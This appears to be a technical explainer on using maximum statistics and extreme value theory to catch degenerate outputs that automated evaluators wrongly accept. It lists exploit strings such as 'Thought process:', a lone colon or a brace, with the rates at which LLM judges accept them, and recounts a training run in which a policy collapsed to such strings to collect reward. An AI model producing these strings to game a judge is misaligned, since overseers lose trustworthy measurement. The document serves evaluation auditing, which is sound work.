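# Maximum-based statistics for detecting degenerate outputs in automated evaluation

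## What is spurious acceptance, and why look at the highest score?

In automated evaluation, a program, not a person, grades what an AI model produces. The program may be a test suite that runs generated code, a rule that compares a final number with an answer key, a reward model (a network that gives each output a score), or a language model instructed to judge the output. Each of these is an *evaluator*, which accepts, rejects or scores an output. Developers use the verdicts to rank models and choose among drafts. In reinforcement learning the verdict is the reward, so training makes the model more likely to produce whatever the evaluator accepts.

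Evaluators sometimes reject good outputs and accept bad ones. Accepting a bad output is a *spurious acceptance*. The plainest cases involve *degenerate outputs*, which make no real attempt at the task, such as an empty reply, a lone colon, one phrase repeated until the length limit, or an agent run with no actions. These are convenient to study because anyone can see that they are wrong, whereas telling a subtly wrong proof from a right one takes an expert. The share of such outputs that an evaluator accepts is its *false-acceptance rate* for that kind of output.

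Most papers call the rate of spurious acceptance the false-positive rate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, defines it as the probability that the evaluator rewards an output, given that the output is incorrect. The survey also distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the reply, such as its format. A model in training can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. A judge that accepts colons as answers is making a systematic error, and a colon is about the easiest output for a model to produce.

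### Ten replies with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the best-documented case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, as the judge. The judge compared each reply with a reference answer and returned YES or NO. Early in the run, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and stayed there. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge kept returning YES. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of the model's outputs ended up as "Thought Process:". They also report a similar failure with another judge, where five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly to empty outputs.

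Zhao and colleagues then tested this deliberately with ten replies: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They gave every judge each reply as the answer to every problem in five benchmarks: 6,000 factual and commonsense questions (Multi-subject RLVR), 5,000 open-domain questions (NaturalReasoning), 1,319 grade-school word problems (GSM8K), 5,000 high-school problems (MATH) and 933 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. None of the ten replies contains an answer, so every YES is an error. The prompt for the general-purpose judges even told them to return NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

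Qwen2.5-72B answered YES to "Thought process:" on 67% to 91% of problems, depending on the benchmark, and Meta's LLaMA3-70B did so on 73% to 91%. The commercial models did better but still performed poorly. GPT-4o accepted a blank space on 35.9% of GSM8K problems, the source of the paper's figure of "up to 35%" for punctuation, and accepted a colon on 24.4%. OpenAI's o1 accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 37.3% of the same problems, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of MATH problems.

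To explain why a capable model would do this, Zhao and colleagues suggested in the first version of their paper that the largest models sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own result, ignoring the submitted reply. They based this guess on how the false-acceptance rate changed with size across the Qwen2.5 family. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, but its verdicts hardly agreed with GPT-4o's. The rate rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. A later experiment fits the guess. When the researchers deleted the question from the prompt, leaving only the reply and the reference, the average rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On the open-domain questions it only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the guess cannot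 be the full explanation.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts had erratic effects. It cut the rate for Qwen2.5-72B on the factual questions from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Retraining worked better. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 new examples to 160,000 existing judging examples. For each new example, they had GPT-4o-mini write a worked solution, kept only its first sentence (usually something like "To solve the problem, we need to find...") and labeled it NO. They checked that none of the ten test strings was in the training data, then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the mixture. The smaller model, Master-RM-7B, accepted the ten strings on 0.1% of problems on average, and on at most 2.9% for any string and benchmark. Its chance-corrected agreement with human graders on 500 ordinary answers was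 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's, so it had not simply learned to reject answers.

An earlier judge, Multi-sub RM, used the same base model but was trained on only the original 160,000 examples. Its average was already down to 1.1%, but its worst case was 11.5%. This suggests that the extra 20,000 examples, which were truncated solutions, mostly lowered the worst case.

Ten strings are a small part of what a model could write. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million sentences for close neighbours of the known strings and found "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o accepted on 50.0% of GSM8K problems. A *probe set*, a fixed list of known degenerate outputs for testing an evaluator, can therefore prove that a fault exists, but a clean result doesn't rule out faults on strings outside the list.

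### Newer judges

All of those judges date from 2025 or before. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, November 2026) reports a similar audit with 14 strings on 471 mathematics problems, in which two recent Qwen models gave very different results. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems (about seven acceptances), "True" on 0.4%, and nothing else. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% and a fake system notice on 0.6%, but it accepted a single opening brace, "{", on 84.7%. Both models' prompts left out the question, a measure that had helped a lot on mathematics in 2025.

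So the fault persists, but not always in the same place, partly because an evaluator is more than a model. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as the whole configuration of model weights, chat template, grading instructions, decoding settings, output parser and serving software, and treats a change in any of them as a new judge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" on 4% to 24% of problems under the prompt of Zhao and colleagues, and on 86% under the prompt that Lyu and colleagues used. The problems also differed, but the gap is large enough that a false-acceptance rate measured in one setup should not be assumed to hold in another.

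High accuracy on real answers does not rule out spurious acceptance. Lyu and colleagues also used the same judge to grade 1,000 real answers, half right and half wrong, and its accuracy was 98.7%. The judge can compare the number in a real wrong answer with the reference, which it cannot do when the answer is a brace.

### Agents that do nothing, and code that passes

Spurious acceptance also occurs with scorers that aren't language models. τ-bench is a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer by calling tools, and its scorer compares the final state of a database with the expected one. Some airline tasks are impossible by design. For example, the customer may want to change a non-refundable ticket, in which case the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic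 Benchmarks* that an agent that returns nothing also leaves the database unchanged. This do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

The scorer correctly identifies the database state, but it is spurious to infer from that state that the agent understands ticketing rules. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same check on τ-bench's retail tasks, where an empty record satisfies only 5 of 115, the ones that require no database change and no particular answer. The scorer has the same weakness in both domains, but far more airline tasks expose it.

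Checking for this takes almost no work. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark of microscope-image analysis, tested its own grading with two fake submissions: an empty folder, and a report describing a complete analysis but with no output files. Both got an outcome score of zero on every task.

Code that passes its tests is a harder case, because the faulty outputs are usually not empty. A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one computation on a graphics processor. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) used 716 candidate kernels to audit six validators, the evaluators that accept or reject generated kernels. The audit checked that the output is correct, that the kernel does the work itself rather than handing it to a forbidden library routine, and that the reported running time covers all of the work. Of the accepted candidates that the audit could decide, 51.7% to 66.9% failed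 it. The validators also rejected 5.2% to 12.2% of the candidates that passed the audit.

Those figures give the share of *accepted* candidates that are bad, whereas a false-acceptance rate is the share of *bad* candidates that are accepted. The figures depend heavily on how many bad candidates are in the pool, and this pool includes some that the researchers built as controls. Most of the failures are also not degenerate outputs, since a kernel with a hidden library call does produce the right numbers. The audit is still relevant because it shows that spurious acceptance occurs even in evaluators that run real tests on real programs.

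Zhang (2026) notes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time that program appears. Unlike random noise, this error does not average out over repeated attempts, so the suite consistently rewards one particular wrong program on one particular task. The same problem occurs with colons.

### How an average hides the fault

Suppose an evaluator accepts one string in a probe set of ten on 80% of problems and never accepts the other nine, while a second evaluator accepts each of the ten on 8% of problems. Both have an average false-acceptance rate of 8%, but the highest rate for a single string is 80% for the first and 8% for the second. A model training against the first evaluator can therefore earn a reward on 80% of problems by always writing the same string, whereas none of the ten strings would earn a reward on more than 8% of problems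 from the second.

Zhao and colleagues' measurements include real examples. For each judge, the table gives the average and maximum of 50 rates, one for every pair of string and benchmark, and shows where the maximum occurs.

| Judge | Average | Highest | Where the highest occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K; "Solution", AIME |
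| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | blank space, NaturalReasoning |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | colon, NaturalReasoning |

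General-Verifier, which its developers fine-tuned specifically to check answers, is safer than GPT-4o by average acceptance rate but much worse by maximum. On the AIME problems, it accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and a blank space 50.5% of the time, but each of the other eight strings less than 6% of the time. Acceptance rates for the newer Qwen3.6-35B are even more lopsided. Its average over all 14 strings is about 6%, nearly all of it from the brace, if we count the strings for which Lyu and colleagues give no rate as zero.

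Averaging over kinds of input can mislead in the same way. Usami and colleagues gave judges two identical replies and counted how often the judge preferred one of them anyway. Llama-3.1-8B did so on all 80 calls in which both replies were empty or blank, and on none of the 40 with ordinary text. The pooled rate of 67% describes neither situation. (The 80 calls repeat just two prompts with the randomness turned off, so they are closer to two observations than to eighty.)

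The maximum is useful when a fault is concentrated in a particular string, task or output and nobody knows beforehand which one, but it isn't better than the average in general. For LLaMA3-70B, the average alone is alarming, and the maximum adds almost nothing. The maximum also doesn't show how many strings fool an evaluator, so it can be the same whether one string does or ten do.

### Three uses of one maximum

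Write X_1, ..., X_n for n scores. The *maximum statistic* is the largest of them:

M_n = max(X_1, ..., X_n)

People use the same formula for three quite different purposes, and a high value means something different in each.

*Auditing an evaluator.* The inputs are a probe set, so we know in advance that they deserve rejection. Each X_i is either the score the evaluator gives one probe (its *acceptance score*, where higher means closer to acceptance) or its acceptance rate for that probe over many problems. A high M_n is evidence against the evaluator. The "Highest" column above lists these maxima for n = 50.

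*Screening a run.* The outputs are whatever the *policy*, the model under training or test, produced, and nobody knows which are degenerate. A separate detector gives each output an *anomaly score*, which is higher when the output is more likely to be degenerate. A high M_n is evidence that at least one output in the run is degenerate, and the output with that score is the one to read first.

Anomaly scores can be very simple. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 downloadable builds of code-writing models in the library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Seven of them, all heavily compressed, solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. They did not crash; they went on streaming text at normal speed. For every output Patodiya recorded four statistics:

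- *repetition*: six times the count of the most frequent run of six consecutive words, divided by the number of words in the output;
- *prompt echo*: the fraction of the prompt's lines, leaving out those of 12 characters or fewer, that reappear word for word in the output;
- whether the output ran into the length limit, here 768 tokens;
- whether any line has the form of a one-line Python function header.

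The repetition score separates long, varied answers from repetitive ones, but it is unreliable for short outputs. A 300-word answer in which no six-word run recurs scores 6/300, or 0.02. One word repeated a hundred times contains 95 identical runs and scores 5.7, and a ten-word sentence repeated ten times scores 0.6. But a genuine eight-word reply scores 6/8, or 0.75, which is higher than the repeated sentence. "Thought process:" scores zero because it has no six-word run. A detector based on repetition alone would therefore miss this string, which ruined the training run of Zhao and colleagues, and would flag many short, correct answers.

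*Selecting an output.* The scores are again acceptance scores, but the outputs are of unknown quality and the user wants to keep the best one, as in best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs and keeps the top scorer. A high M_n is a good sign here only if the top-scoring output is not one the evaluator accepts spuriously. Li and colleagues studied the simpler case of selection by accept-or-reject verdicts. On a pool of 232 kernel tasks, 15.1% to 40.5% of the candidates selected with the existing validators were unsafe. Their stricter audit reduced this to between 1.6% and 3.2%, but it offered a candidate for only 62 of the tasks.

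Confusing the three leads to mistakes. An evaluator that passes an audit on ten strings may still choose an eleventh during selection. A colon can get both a high acceptance score and a low anomaly score, so neither score would indicate a problem.

### What counts as high

A maximum means little without something to compare it with. The *null distribution* of a statistic is how it varies when nothing is wrong. We can approximate it for M_n by running a healthy model a thousand times and recording M_n each time. The *false-alarm rate* of a threshold is the probability that M_n exceeds it when nothing is wrong, and *calibration* means choosing the threshold to get the intended false-alarm rate. *Power* is the probability that M_n exceeds the threshold when something is wrong. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-alarm rate and power. A *quantile* is the value below which a given share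 of the scores lie. The 95% quantile of a run therefore doesn't depend on how high the top 5% of scores are, while a single high score can change the maximum.

That sensitivity also causes false alarms, as data from Lyu and colleagues show. They wrote rule-based detectors for 14 families of degenerate reply, and these flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions. They also sampled 174,760 responses from an ordinary small model before any training against a judge, and 19 of them, roughly one in 9,000, fell into one of the families. At that rate, one of their training runs, which contains 76,800 responses, would include about eight degenerate replies even if nothing were wrong. A control run in which no exploitation took hold included five. If the anomaly score is 1 for a flagged reply and 0 otherwise, the maximum over such a run is 1, so an alarm that fires on any flagged reply would go off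 in nearly every healthy run of that size.

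## How does the maximum grow with the number of samples?

Adding outputs to a run can raise the highest score but never lower it. To interpret a maximum, we therefore need to know how much of it is due to the number of outputs, n, alone. We start with yes-or-no verdicts, the easiest case.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

Suppose an evaluator accepts a certain kind of degenerate output with probability p, and each verdict is independent of the others. It rejects one such output with probability 1 − p and all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so

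P(at least one acceptance) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an acceptance scores 1 and a rejection scores 0, this is the probability that M_n equals 1. For p = 0.1%, it is 9.5% at n = 100, 63% at n = 1,000 and above 99.99% at n = 10,000. An audit of a hundred outputs would probably miss a fault this rare, while a training run that produced ten thousand outputs would almost certainly encounter it.

The product np is the expected number of acceptances, and it approximates the probability of at least one acceptance only while it is small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. Such a model would produce one harmful output a day on average, but about 37% of days would have none.

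Angell and colleagues also measured how often rare outputs turn up in practice. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models and used a judge model to decide which replies were harmful. For each request, they compared the one reply a model gives when it always picks the most likely next token with 10,000 random replies. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

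No single p fits these results. Some requests got a harmful reply on the first attempt, while about a quarter of those sent to Llama-3.1-8B got none in 10,000 attempts, so p is probably below 0.03% for most of that quarter. When the outputs have different probabilities p_1, ..., p_n, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)...(1 − p_n), and a few large values can account for nearly all of the risk.

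With 10,000 replies per request, the judge's mistakes also start to matter. By the same formula, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of safe requests. The Olmo result limits how high the error rate could be on that model's replies. If the mistakes were spread evenly across requests, a rate much above one in 50,000 would have produced more than the observed 17.9%.

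### How many items must someone read?

The formula can also be solved for the number of items a person must read to see a fault. Ballı (2026) used it this way in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* after every statistical check had missed a fault.

Ballı tested judges in Turkish and English on pairs of answers, one faithful to a source text and one deliberately wrong. The judge GLM had a selection accuracy of 0.64 in Turkish and 0.96 in English, and the gap appeared with 50 items and again with 500. Ballı plausibly attributed the gap to GLM's training data, which was mostly Chinese and English. In a controlled experiment, a different model wrote the wrong answers, and GLM's accuracy rose from 0.61 to 1.00. This looked like a real interaction between the judge and the model that wrote the answers. A later comparison of lengths seemed to explain it. The first model's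 wrong answers averaged about two words and the second's about forty-five, and such short answers might be hardest for the judge with the weakest Turkish.

The false effect came from a bug. Ballı had set a limit of five tokens for the judges' one-letter verdicts, and it also applied to the model that wrote the wrong answers. When Ballı finally read those answers, none was well formed: 81.0% were the first words of a conversational opener, 12.2% were copies of the correct answer and the rest were other fragments. With a limit of 300 tokens, 98.8% of the wrong answers were valid and GLM's accuracy rose to 1.00. The degenerate outputs were in the test material, and the larger sample, the replication, the explanation and the controlled experiment had all made the effect more convincing.

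To see at least one faulty item with confidence C when a share p of the items is faulty, a reader needs

n ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

A random sample has at least a 99% chance of including a faulty item if it contains 7 items when half are faulty, 13 when 30% are, 21 when 20% are and 44 when 10% are. Ballı recommends reading fifteen to twenty items from every combination of model, language and prompt before computing any statistics.

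That is plenty for a fault that affects every item, but rarer faults require many more. The reader needs 459 items at a fault rate of 1% and 4,603 at 0.1%. Lyu and colleagues found roughly one degenerate reply in 9,000 from an ordinary model, and a fault that rare requires about 42,000 items. With 99% confidence, fifteen clean items rule out only fault rates above 26%. An anomaly score can reduce the reading by ranking all the outputs so that a reader checks only the top few, provided that the faulty ones score high.

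### From verdicts to graded scores

Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is at most x. The maximum is at most x exactly when every one of the n scores is, so for independent scores from the same distribution

P(M_n ≤ x) = F(x)^n

This holds for every n and every F. It is the yes-or-no formula with "scores above x" in place of "accepted" and p = 1 − F(x).

The formula shows roughly where the maximum will fall. Let a_n be the value that one score in n exceeds on average, so that n(1 − F(a_n)) = 1. For large n, the maximum lies above a_n about 63% of the time. With a hundred outputs, the maximum is near the top-1% point of the distribution, and with ten thousand it is near the top-0.01% point. How fast it grows therefore depends on the upper tail of F, and hardly at all on the average score or the bulk of the outputs.

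The main theorem on this subject carries the names of Ronald Fisher, Leonard Tippett and Boris Gnedenko, who worked it out between 1928 and 1943. It is a rough counterpart of the central limit theorem, which covers averages. Suppose we can find constants a_n and b_n > 0 such that the distribution of (M_n − a_n)/b_n settles, as n grows, on a limit that is not just a single point. Then, apart from shifting and rescaling, the limit must be one of three distributions:

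- *Gumbel*: exp(−e^(−z)), for all z;
- *Fréchet*: exp(−z^(−α)), for z > 0, with α > 0;
- *Weibull*: exp(−(−z)^β), for z < 0, with β > 0.

The theorem applies only when a limit exists, and for some scores none does. When one exists, the upper tail determines which of the three it is (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019, *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*). The limit is Gumbel for tails that thin out faster than any power of x, Fréchet for tails that fall off like a power of x, and Weibull for scores with a ceiling that they approach gradually.

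For example, if scores are exponentially distributed, then 1 − F(x) = e^(−x), and the value that one score in n exceeds is log n (logarithms are natural unless marked otherwise). Substituting x = log n + z into the distribution of the maximum gives (1 − e^(−z)/n)^n, which approaches the Gumbel distribution, exp(−e^(−z)), as n grows. Each tenfold increase in n therefore raises the maximum by log 10, or about 2.3, while its spread stays the same.

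Gaussian scores have a thinner tail, roughly e^(−x²/2). Setting that equal to 1/n gives x = √(2 log n), which grows very slowly. For a power-law tail, 1 − F(x) = x^(−α), the same step gives x = n^(1/α), which grows much faster. The table shows the expected maximum in each distribution's own units.

| Scores | Limit | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Weibull | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | gap to 1 shrinks like 1/n |
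| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | Gumbel | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 | roughly √(2 log n) |
| Exponential, mean 1 | Gumbel | 5.19 | 7.49 | 9.79 | log n |
| Power law, α = 2 | Fréchet | 17.7 | 56.1 | 177 | √n |

In a sample of a hundred scores, a maximum of 5 would be nearly impossible if the scores were standard Gaussian, ordinary if they were exponential, and surprisingly low if they came from the power law. Anyone who assumes the wrong tail will misjudge the maximum, even if they have the mean and standard deviation right.

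The growth formulas are rough. For Gaussian scores, √(2 log n) gives 3.03, 3.72 and 4.29 at the three sample sizes, each about half a standard deviation too high. Majumdar and colleagues warn that convergence to the limits is so slow that simulations and experiments rarely show the limiting distributions clearly. If F is known, or there are enough healthy outputs to estimate it well, F(x)^n is the safer formula. The three limits are more useful for guessing at parts of the tail that nobody has sampled.

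The limit also depends on the scale. If X is exponential, then e^X follows a power law and −e^(−X) has an upper bound of zero, so changing the scale can turn a Gumbel case into a Fréchet or a Weibull one. These transformations preserve order, so the same output still has the highest score.

### When degenerate outputs form their own cluster

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, found that the scores reward models give to many replies to one prompt resembled a mixture of Gaussians. They approximate the best score among n replies with the Gaussian formula, but count only the replies that belong to the largest component. If that component contains a share w of the replies, the effective sample size is wn.

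Degenerate outputs could easily form a small, separate component of the score distribution, since identical strings tend to get identical scores. Suppose ordinary outputs have standard Gaussian anomaly scores, while one output in 1,000 is a lone colon that always scores 6. The expected maximum is then 2.8 at n = 100, 5.0 at n = 1,000 and 6.0 at n = 10,000, compared with 2.5, 3.2 and 3.9 without the colon. The rise between 100 and 1,000 comes mainly from the higher chance of drawing at least one colon, which goes from 9.5% to 63%, rather than from the Gaussian tail. About 90% of runs with 100 outputs would contain no colon, and their scores would give no evidence that colons occur.

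### Scores with a ceiling

Evaluator scores often have a highest possible value, such as 10 out of 10 or an acceptance rate of 100%. If scores can come arbitrarily close to this ceiling, the maximum keeps rising slowly as n grows. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, give an example from a simplified model of best-of-k selection, where the reward is minus the squared distance between a guess and a target, so it can't exceed zero. With an ideal reward, the closest of k guesses lies at a distance of order 1/k from the target, because the guesses are spread about evenly near it. The expected squared error therefore shrinks like 1/k².

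When scores are whole numbers on a bounded scale, the maximum can reach the top score and stop growing. Suppose a judge grades from 1 to 10 and gives 2% of ordinary outputs a 10. The maximum of a hundred outputs is 10 with probability 87%, and the maximum of a thousand is almost always 10, with about twenty outputs sharing it. Neither more samples nor a degenerate output that also gets a 10 can then raise the maximum. This is one of the cases with no limit in the theorem's sense, because no rescaling can spread out a maximum that stays at the top value.

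Ties are common even in small samples. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a judge score four candidate replies to each of 5,000 prompts, and 67% of the pairwise comparisons were ties. The scoring format may be a bigger cause than the choice of judge. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) tested three judges with each of five scoring formats and found that the format determined how many ties the scores contained. Pipelines that keep the top-scoring outputs break those ties at random.

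One way to break ties is to use the probabilities that a judge model assigns to all the possible grades. The usual practice is to report only the most likely grade, but *TrustJudge* (2025) uses the average grade under those probabilities. If a judge assigns 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the average is 4.4. If it assigns the 40% to a 3 instead, the average is 3.6. The usual practice would report 4 in both cases. Averaging breaks many ties, but scores still can't exceed the top grade, and a judge that assigns 100% to the top grade for a lone colon will still give it that grade.

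### Comparing runs of different sizes

If two runs have scores from the same continuous distribution, one with 100 outputs and the other with 10,000, each of the 10,100 outputs is equally likely to have the highest score. The larger run therefore has the higher maximum with probability 10,000/10,100, or about 99%, however heavy the distribution's tail is. Ranking models by their worst output without matching sample sizes will therefore mostly reflect how many outputs each model produced.

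A simple solution is to fix the number of draws in the metric's definition. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a benchmark of offensive text from language models, did this early on. It takes 25 generations per prompt, scores each for toxicity from 0 to 1, and records the highest score. The average of these maxima over the prompts is the *expected maximum toxicity*. A companion metric is the probability that at least one of the 25 generations scores 0.5 or more. This probability was near or above one half for all five models in the original test, even on non-toxic prompts.

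That probability is high largely because it covers 25 generations. If every generation independently had the same chance of crossing the threshold, a 50% probability over 25 generations would correspond to 2.7% for a single generation and 94% for a hundred. Readers therefore need to know k, the number of generations, to interpret any of these figures.

The scorer has to stay fixed too. *Whispering Experts* (2024) kept the 25 generations but replaced the Perspective API, the online service that had supplied the toxicity scores, because the model behind such a service can change without notice.

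Anyone who already has n scores can estimate the expected maximum of any smaller number of draws, k, without sampling again. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, x_(1) ≤ ... ≤ x_(n), and imagine every possible subset of k of them. The score x_(i) is the highest in a subset when the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 scores below it. Averaging the maximum over all subsets therefore gives

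U = Σ x_(i) · C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), summed from i = k to n,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 and k = 2, there are ten pairs. The 2 is the higher score in one of them, the 3 in two, the 4 in three and the 10 in four, so U = (2 + 6 + 12 + 40)/10 = 6.0. To compare a run of 100 outputs with one of 10,000, we could compute U at k = 100 for both.

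*Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compares this estimator with two others for use in hyperparameter search, where the best training run looks better the more runs there are. U is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples is the true value. The main alternative, V, is calculated as if the k draws could pick the same score more than once. Its weight on x_(i) is (i/n)^k − ((i − 1)/n)^k, which gives 5.6 in the example above. V is too low on average but varies less than U.

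In simulations with 30 scores, V had the smallest mean squared error. Dodge and colleagues also compared two text classifiers on 15 to 30 training runs each, with k equal to the number of runs. Using U led to the wrong choice of classifier more often than using V, and they recommend V. The choice is less clear for detecting degenerate outputs, because an underestimate makes an evaluator or a run look better than it is. When k is far below n, the estimators give nearly the same value, so the choice hardly matters. When k = n, U equals the observed maximum.

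### Forecasting beyond the sample

Neither estimator can exceed the highest score already seen. To predict the maximum of 100,000 outputs from a sample of 1,000, we have to assume something about the shape of the tail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tested one such assumption on harmful behaviours.

They start from the *elicitation probability* of a query, the probability that a model's reply to it shows the behaviour in question. Even if no reply has shown it so far, the probability is usually above zero, so it can serve as a continuous score. They then forecast the largest elicitation probability among n future queries in four steps:

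1. Measure the elicitation probability p for each of m queries.
2. Convert it to ψ = −log(−log p), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line.
3. For the ten highest values of ψ, fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert the result back to a probability.

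The straight line comes from the Gumbel case, in which the tail above a high value falls off exponentially. As a made-up example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Between those two points, −log p shrinks by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, so one query in 10,000 should reach 4.6% and one in 100,000 should reach 13%.

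The main test covered 19 kinds of hazardous technical information and four models, two Claude assistants and their base models. For each kind, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries, fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them, and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared this *Gumbel-tail* fit with a log-normal fit, which treats ψ as Gaussian and uses the mean and standard deviation of all its values.

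The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), and the log-normal forecasts by 2.4 (a factor of about 240). The Gumbel-tail errors varied widely, with 72% of forecasts within one order of magnitude. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders on average.

The two methods also err in different directions. The Gumbel-tail fit was too low 34% of the time and the log-normal fit 72% of the time, while an unbiased method would be too low about half the time. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones for safety because they make a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail fit tends to overestimate, which can cause false alarms. In a separate experiment on choosing between two query-writing models, its overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

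In forecasts from 100 queries to 10,000, the Gumbel-tail fit did no better than the log-normal fit, with errors of 2.15 and 2.10 orders of magnitude. From 1,000 queries, the Gumbel-tail error fell to 1.29, while the log-normal error fell only to 2.03. This is probably because the ten highest values are the top 10% of 100 queries but the top 1% of 1,000, and only the top 1% are really in the tail. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Ordinary values distort the line if the fit includes too many values, and chance variation has a large effect on it if the fit includes too few.

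Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to get from the model's output probabilities. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time when the highest probability would exceed one half. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model with various system prompts would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The Gumbel-tail fit again did better on single questions, with an average absolute error of 0.05 in probability against the other method's 0.12, but the two methods did about equally well on averages over several questions.

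Choosing the Gumbel case in advance is a strong assumption. Engelke and colleagues write the three limits as one family with a shape parameter γ, which is positive for Fréchet, zero for Gumbel and negative for Weibull. In their formula for high quantiles, the distance from the score that 1% of outputs exceed to the score that 0.001% exceed is 6.9 units of scale if γ = 0, 14.9 if γ = 0.2, and 3.7 if γ = −0.2. It is hard to distinguish these values of γ with only ten points.

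### Measuring small probabilities more cheaply

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for every query, and small ones are expensive to measure. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 needs tens of thousands of replies before the count means much. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They build an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, draw replies from that version and correct for the difference. If the unsafe version is 2,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain reply, that reply counts as 1/2,000 of a hit. The estimate is the average

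(1/k) Σ h(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i),

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of the reply x_i under the original and the unsafe model. This average is unbiased as long as the unsafe model can produce everything the original can. It matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights.

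The estimates were very sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The paraphrases generally kept the meaning and used no tricks to get past the safeguards, but the probability of a harmful reply often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it went from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

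They then estimated F, the distribution of these probabilities, from 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases and applied the law of the maximum directly, using 1 − F(τ)^n to predict the chance that the worst of n queries from the other 70% would exceed a threshold τ. The predictions were close, but this was a fairly easy test because a random split puts paraphrases of the same request on both sides. It also involved no extrapolation, because the estimated F equals 1 above the highest value in the 30% sample, which makes the predicted risk there zero.

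### What the formulas assume

These experiments used harmful or misaligned replies, so applying their methods to blank or repetitive ones relies on an analogy. The analogy should hold if the scores meet the same conditions, but degenerate outputs can violate several of them.

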